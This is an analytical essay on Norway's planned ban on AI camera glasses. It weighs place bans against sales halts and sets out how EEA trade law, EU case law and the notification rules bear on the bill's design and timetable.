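Tung's position follows from her general view that legislators should forbid harmful uses of technology and make demands on the companies. She wrote that Norway could not build a society in which technology "must be banned because someone can misuse it". In late August she wrote more bluntly that there was little point in banning individual products.

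A rule against secret filming appeals to lawyers for good reasons. It covers glasses, phones and cameras hidden in clothes hooks, and it would still apply if a company put a lens in an earbud. It also does not restrict tourists who film only the sea. But such a rule works only if somebody discovers the filming, and the glasses make that much less likely.

Norwegian law sometimes forbids people to carry an object because its misuse is hard to stop in time. According to Tung, Nilsen had compared a ban on the glasses to the ban on carrying knives in public. Tung called this a gross simplification at best. She argued that knives are so plainly dangerous that a special ban makes sense, whereas nobody designed smart glasses to hurt, threaten or kill, and people use them to listen to music and take calls.

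Norway bans knives in public even though most are made for harmless uses such as cutting bread, so a harmless purpose doesn't by itself set AI glasses apart. The knife ban has exceptions for work, outdoor life and similar respectable purposes, which are quite close to the exemptions Micaelsen has promised for AI glasses. Tung is right that a stabbing is far worse than an unwanted video. The comparison therefore supports a similar law for AI glasses, but with much milder penalties and in fewer places.

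Tung was also more open to rules for specific places than her headline suggested. She wrote that it would be natural not to allow smart glasses in some places and situations, such as Oslo's new government quarter, where visitors may not film with glasses or phones. She thought kindergartens, schools and universities might want their own rules and could make them locally.

Both ministers would keep the glasses out of some places, and they disagree mainly about who should decide. A school that writes its own rule can adapt it to its pupils and change it next term. Parks have no equivalent of a headteacher to set such rules. Municipalities can pass by-laws on public order, but these need state approval and could differ from town to town. National law has the clearest advantage in open public places, although the ban is also hardest to enforce there and the reasons for it are weakest.

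### Stopping sales instead

In July, Line Coll of the Data Protection Authority suggested considering a halt to sales of AI glasses. "We must at least have a debate and get a good study quickly," she said, according to Teknisk Ukeblad. SV later demanded a halt to sales until regulation is in place.

On 6 October, the day after the government's announcement, Finn Myrstad of the Consumer Council urged retailers to stop selling the glasses until the authorities had clarified whether they were legal. He told NTB that the glasses pave the way for "a surveillance society that very few people want" and that he was surprised the chains had chosen to stock them. According to Digi.no, the Council had warned in August of an enormous potential for misuse and had previously asked for a total ban.

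Synsam, Brilleland and Interoptik did not answer NTB's questions that Monday afternoon about whether they would stop selling the glasses. That does not mean they refused, but Brilleland and Interoptik have an obvious reason to hesitate because their owner, EssilorLuxottica, makes the glasses with Meta. Synsam has more freedom to decide. Specsavers was not selling the glasses.

A chain can stop selling AI glasses without a ban. *Norway plans temporary ban on AI glasses in parks, schools and gyms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Dutch optician Hans Anders stopped selling Ray-Ban Meta glasses in the Netherlands and Belgium the week before Norway's announcement. TechRadar's *Norway set to become first country to slap a temporary ban* put the number of shops at more than 400. Customers can still buy the glasses elsewhere, so the decision probably did more to improve the chain's reputation and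 put pressure on its competitors than to reduce the number of glasses on Dutch streets.

Myrstad had argued for voluntary action as early as July, because a ban might take a long time. According to Teknisk Ukeblad, he compared opticians to toy shops, which people expect not to sell unsafe products to children. The comparison is imperfect because an unsafe toy harms the child who gets it, whereas the glasses mostly harm people other than the wearer. That arguably makes the shop's responsibility greater, since the buyer has less reason to be careful. Myrstad also wanted stronger supervision, so that the authorities could assess products like these as they reach the market.

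A ban on sales and a ban on use in public places would affect different people. Stopping sales would slow the spread of the glasses, which is the government's first concern, and lifeguards and other staff would not have to check whether people are wearing them. It would not affect glasses that people already own, and Norwegians could still order a pair from abroad or buy one in Sweden. It would also prevent sales to people who want the glasses only for use at home, and to blind people unless the law made an exception. A ban on use in public places would let all these people buy the glasses but would restrict every owner in those places, including beaches.

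If the aim is to gain time, stopping sales would work better than banning the glasses in public places. The government's plan lets sales continue, and everyone who buys a pair while the experts work has a reason to resist whatever they propose. Retail chains could also stop sales voluntarily and immediately, but each would have to decide separately because competition law can forbid competitors from agreeing to stop selling a legal product.

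A compulsory halt to sales is much harder to defend under European trade law. Wireless glasses fall under the EU's rules on radio equipment, which also apply in Norway. States may not block the sale of equipment that complies with those rules for reasons the rules already cover, including safeguards for personal data. Norway could answer that it is worried about what the owner films rather than the product's data security. It might win, but its case would be weaker than for a rule restricting use of the glasses at swimming pools.

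### The EEA test for a place ban

Even a rule about swimming pools can conflict with the EEA agreement, which forbids measures that have the same effect as a limit on imports. A lawyer would test the ban in four steps:

1. Does the rule hinder trade in the glasses?
2. If so, does it pursue a legitimate aim?
3. Is it suitable for achieving that aim?
4. Does it go further than necessary?

In two 2009 judgments, the EU's Court of Justice explained how restricting a product's use can hinder trade. In *Commission v Italy*, Italy had banned motorcycles from towing trailers. Shops could still sell trailers designed for motorcycles, but the Court held that consumers had practically no interest in buying trailers they could not use. In *Mickelsson and Roos*, Sweden had prosecuted two men for riding jet skis outside permitted waters. The Court reasoned that people who may use a product only in a very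 limited way will have only a limited interest in buying it. The EFTA Court, which interprets the EEA agreement for Norway, normally follows such rulings.

A court would look at the whole law, not just its effect in one kind of place. A ban on AI glasses only in changing rooms would scarcely affect sales, because people don't buy the glasses to use there, and a ban only at beaches would affect sales a little more. But the government's list also includes parks, museums, shopping centres, concerts and sporting events, which cover much of what people buy the glasses to film. Owners could still use them at home and in the street, so the law would restrict the glasses less than Sweden restricted watercraft. Norway could argue that the law does not hinder trade, but the ministry would be wise to prepare for a court to find that it does.

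The agreement's rule against trade barriers covers only goods that originate in the EEA, so it may not protect glasses assembled in Asia. This gives Norway one possible defence of the ban. The defence is fragile because Norway would have to show where each model originates, and a model's origin could change whenever its manufacturer moved production.

Norway should easily satisfy the second step, which requires a legitimate aim. The Court of Justice accepts the protection of children and of fundamental rights as legitimate aims, and privacy is a fundamental right both on the beach and in the changing room.

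The two places differ at the third step, suitability. A measure is suitable if it contributes to its aim and the state pursues that aim consistently. Gyms commonly forbid phones in changing rooms, so banning glasses there would extend a rule that visitors already know. The same reasoning applies to swimming pools, which Stanciuc also lists among the places the ban could cover.

Meta could ask why Norway would restrict AI glasses on a beach where everyone may film with a phone. The government would answer that people can see a phone. It would be harder to explain why the glasses' concealed camera is acceptable on the promenade behind the beach. The law need not work perfectly to be suitable, but a ban that nobody enforced would be hard to defend as a serious contribution to privacy.

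The fourth step is to ask whether a milder rule would protect people as well. In a changing room, hardly any would. A rule against filming would take effect only after someone had taken a picture, and one picture is enough to cause the harm. A better recording light would only tell people that somebody had just photographed them naked. The ban would also be only a slight burden on wearers, as most people take their glasses off to shower anyway.

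Norway could take several milder measures on beaches, such as forbidding people to film strangers without consent, requiring a cover over the camera, or applying the ban only to beaches with signs. Each has drawbacks, and the Italian judgment helps the government's case for a broader ban. Italy did not have to prove that no other conceivable measure would have worked, and the Court allowed it to choose a general and simple rule that drivers could understand and the authorities could supervise. A ban on AI glasses on all beaches is certainly simpler than a rule that depends on who is in the picture.

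The Swedish judgment supports the opposite conclusion. Sweden's rules allowed watercraft on the main navigable waterways and let county authorities designate other waters. The Court inferred from this that the craft did no unacceptable damage on some waters. A general ban on those waters would therefore go too far, and Sweden could rely on its rules only if the authorities had designated suitable waters within a reasonable time.

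A Norwegian ban on every beach would invite the same criticism, because it would protect hundreds of half-dressed people on a bathing beach in July but would also apply to empty shores in February, where there is nobody to protect. A law that covered only marked beaches during the bathing season would be much easier to defend. So would a law that expired on a fixed date, because it would burden wearers for a shorter time.

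The changing-room ban would almost certainly pass all four steps, and a limited beach ban would probably pass too. A ban on every beach, park and shopping centre might pass, but the government would need better evidence about the recording light and misuse than it has published.

### Notification and the timetable

Norway must notify the European authorities of draft technical rules, as it did for the social media age limit, and other states can then comment. The standard waiting period is three months, according to CMS Kluge's *Norway Set to Introduce Age Limit for Social Media* (2026).

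The AI glasses bill less clearly counts as a technical rule. The definition includes bans on the sale or use of a product, but in *Lindberg* (2005), a case about Swedish gaming machines, the Court of Justice held that a ban on use qualifies only if it leaves no more than marginal uses. The ban on AI glasses would still allow many uses. It could qualify instead as a condition of use if it significantly influenced how companies design or market the glasses. For example, a rule that exempted glasses with a physical camera cover might lead Meta to add one.

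Norway has notified bans on technology before, including a draft ban, recorded by the European Commission, on devices and apps that warn drivers of traffic checks. The draft would also have let the ministry make detailed rules on selling them. The consultation included a milder alternative that would not have banned possession of an app. A bill on AI glasses that addressed sales would resemble that draft.

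If the ministry is unsure whether it must notify the ban, it has good reason to do so. In *CIA Security* (1996), the Court of Justice ruled that national courts must not apply a technical rule to private parties if the state failed to notify it as required. Anyone fined under the ban could make this argument, and if a Norwegian court accepted it, every other fine would be at risk too.

Notification doesn't have to delay the law. The ministry could notify the draft on the day it opened the public consultation, so that the consultation and the waiting period after notification ran at the same time. If it did this around New Year, the waiting period would end in early April, in time for a bill in the spring. For the Storting to vote in June, the ministry would have to notify the draft by about the beginning of March. If it notified the draft only after dealing with the consultation replies,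 the vote would probably move to the autumn.

A state can skip the wait under an urgent procedure, but Norway would struggle to use it. The state must face serious and unforeseeable circumstances that affect matters such as public health or safety, and must need the rule too quickly for any consultation. For rules on services, the protection of minors can also qualify. Meta has sold camera glasses since 2021, and Norway's government will have spent at least half a year on the bill, so the situation looks neither unforeseeable nor too urgent for consultation. New evidence of a sudden rise in abuse might change that.

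A late amendment could cause a longer delay than the first notification. A state must notify again if it significantly widens a draft or makes it stricter. If SV persuaded the committee in May to add a halt to sales, Norway would probably have to send the new text to Europe and wait another three months, which would push the vote past the summer. SV would do better to press for the halt before the ministry notifies the draft.
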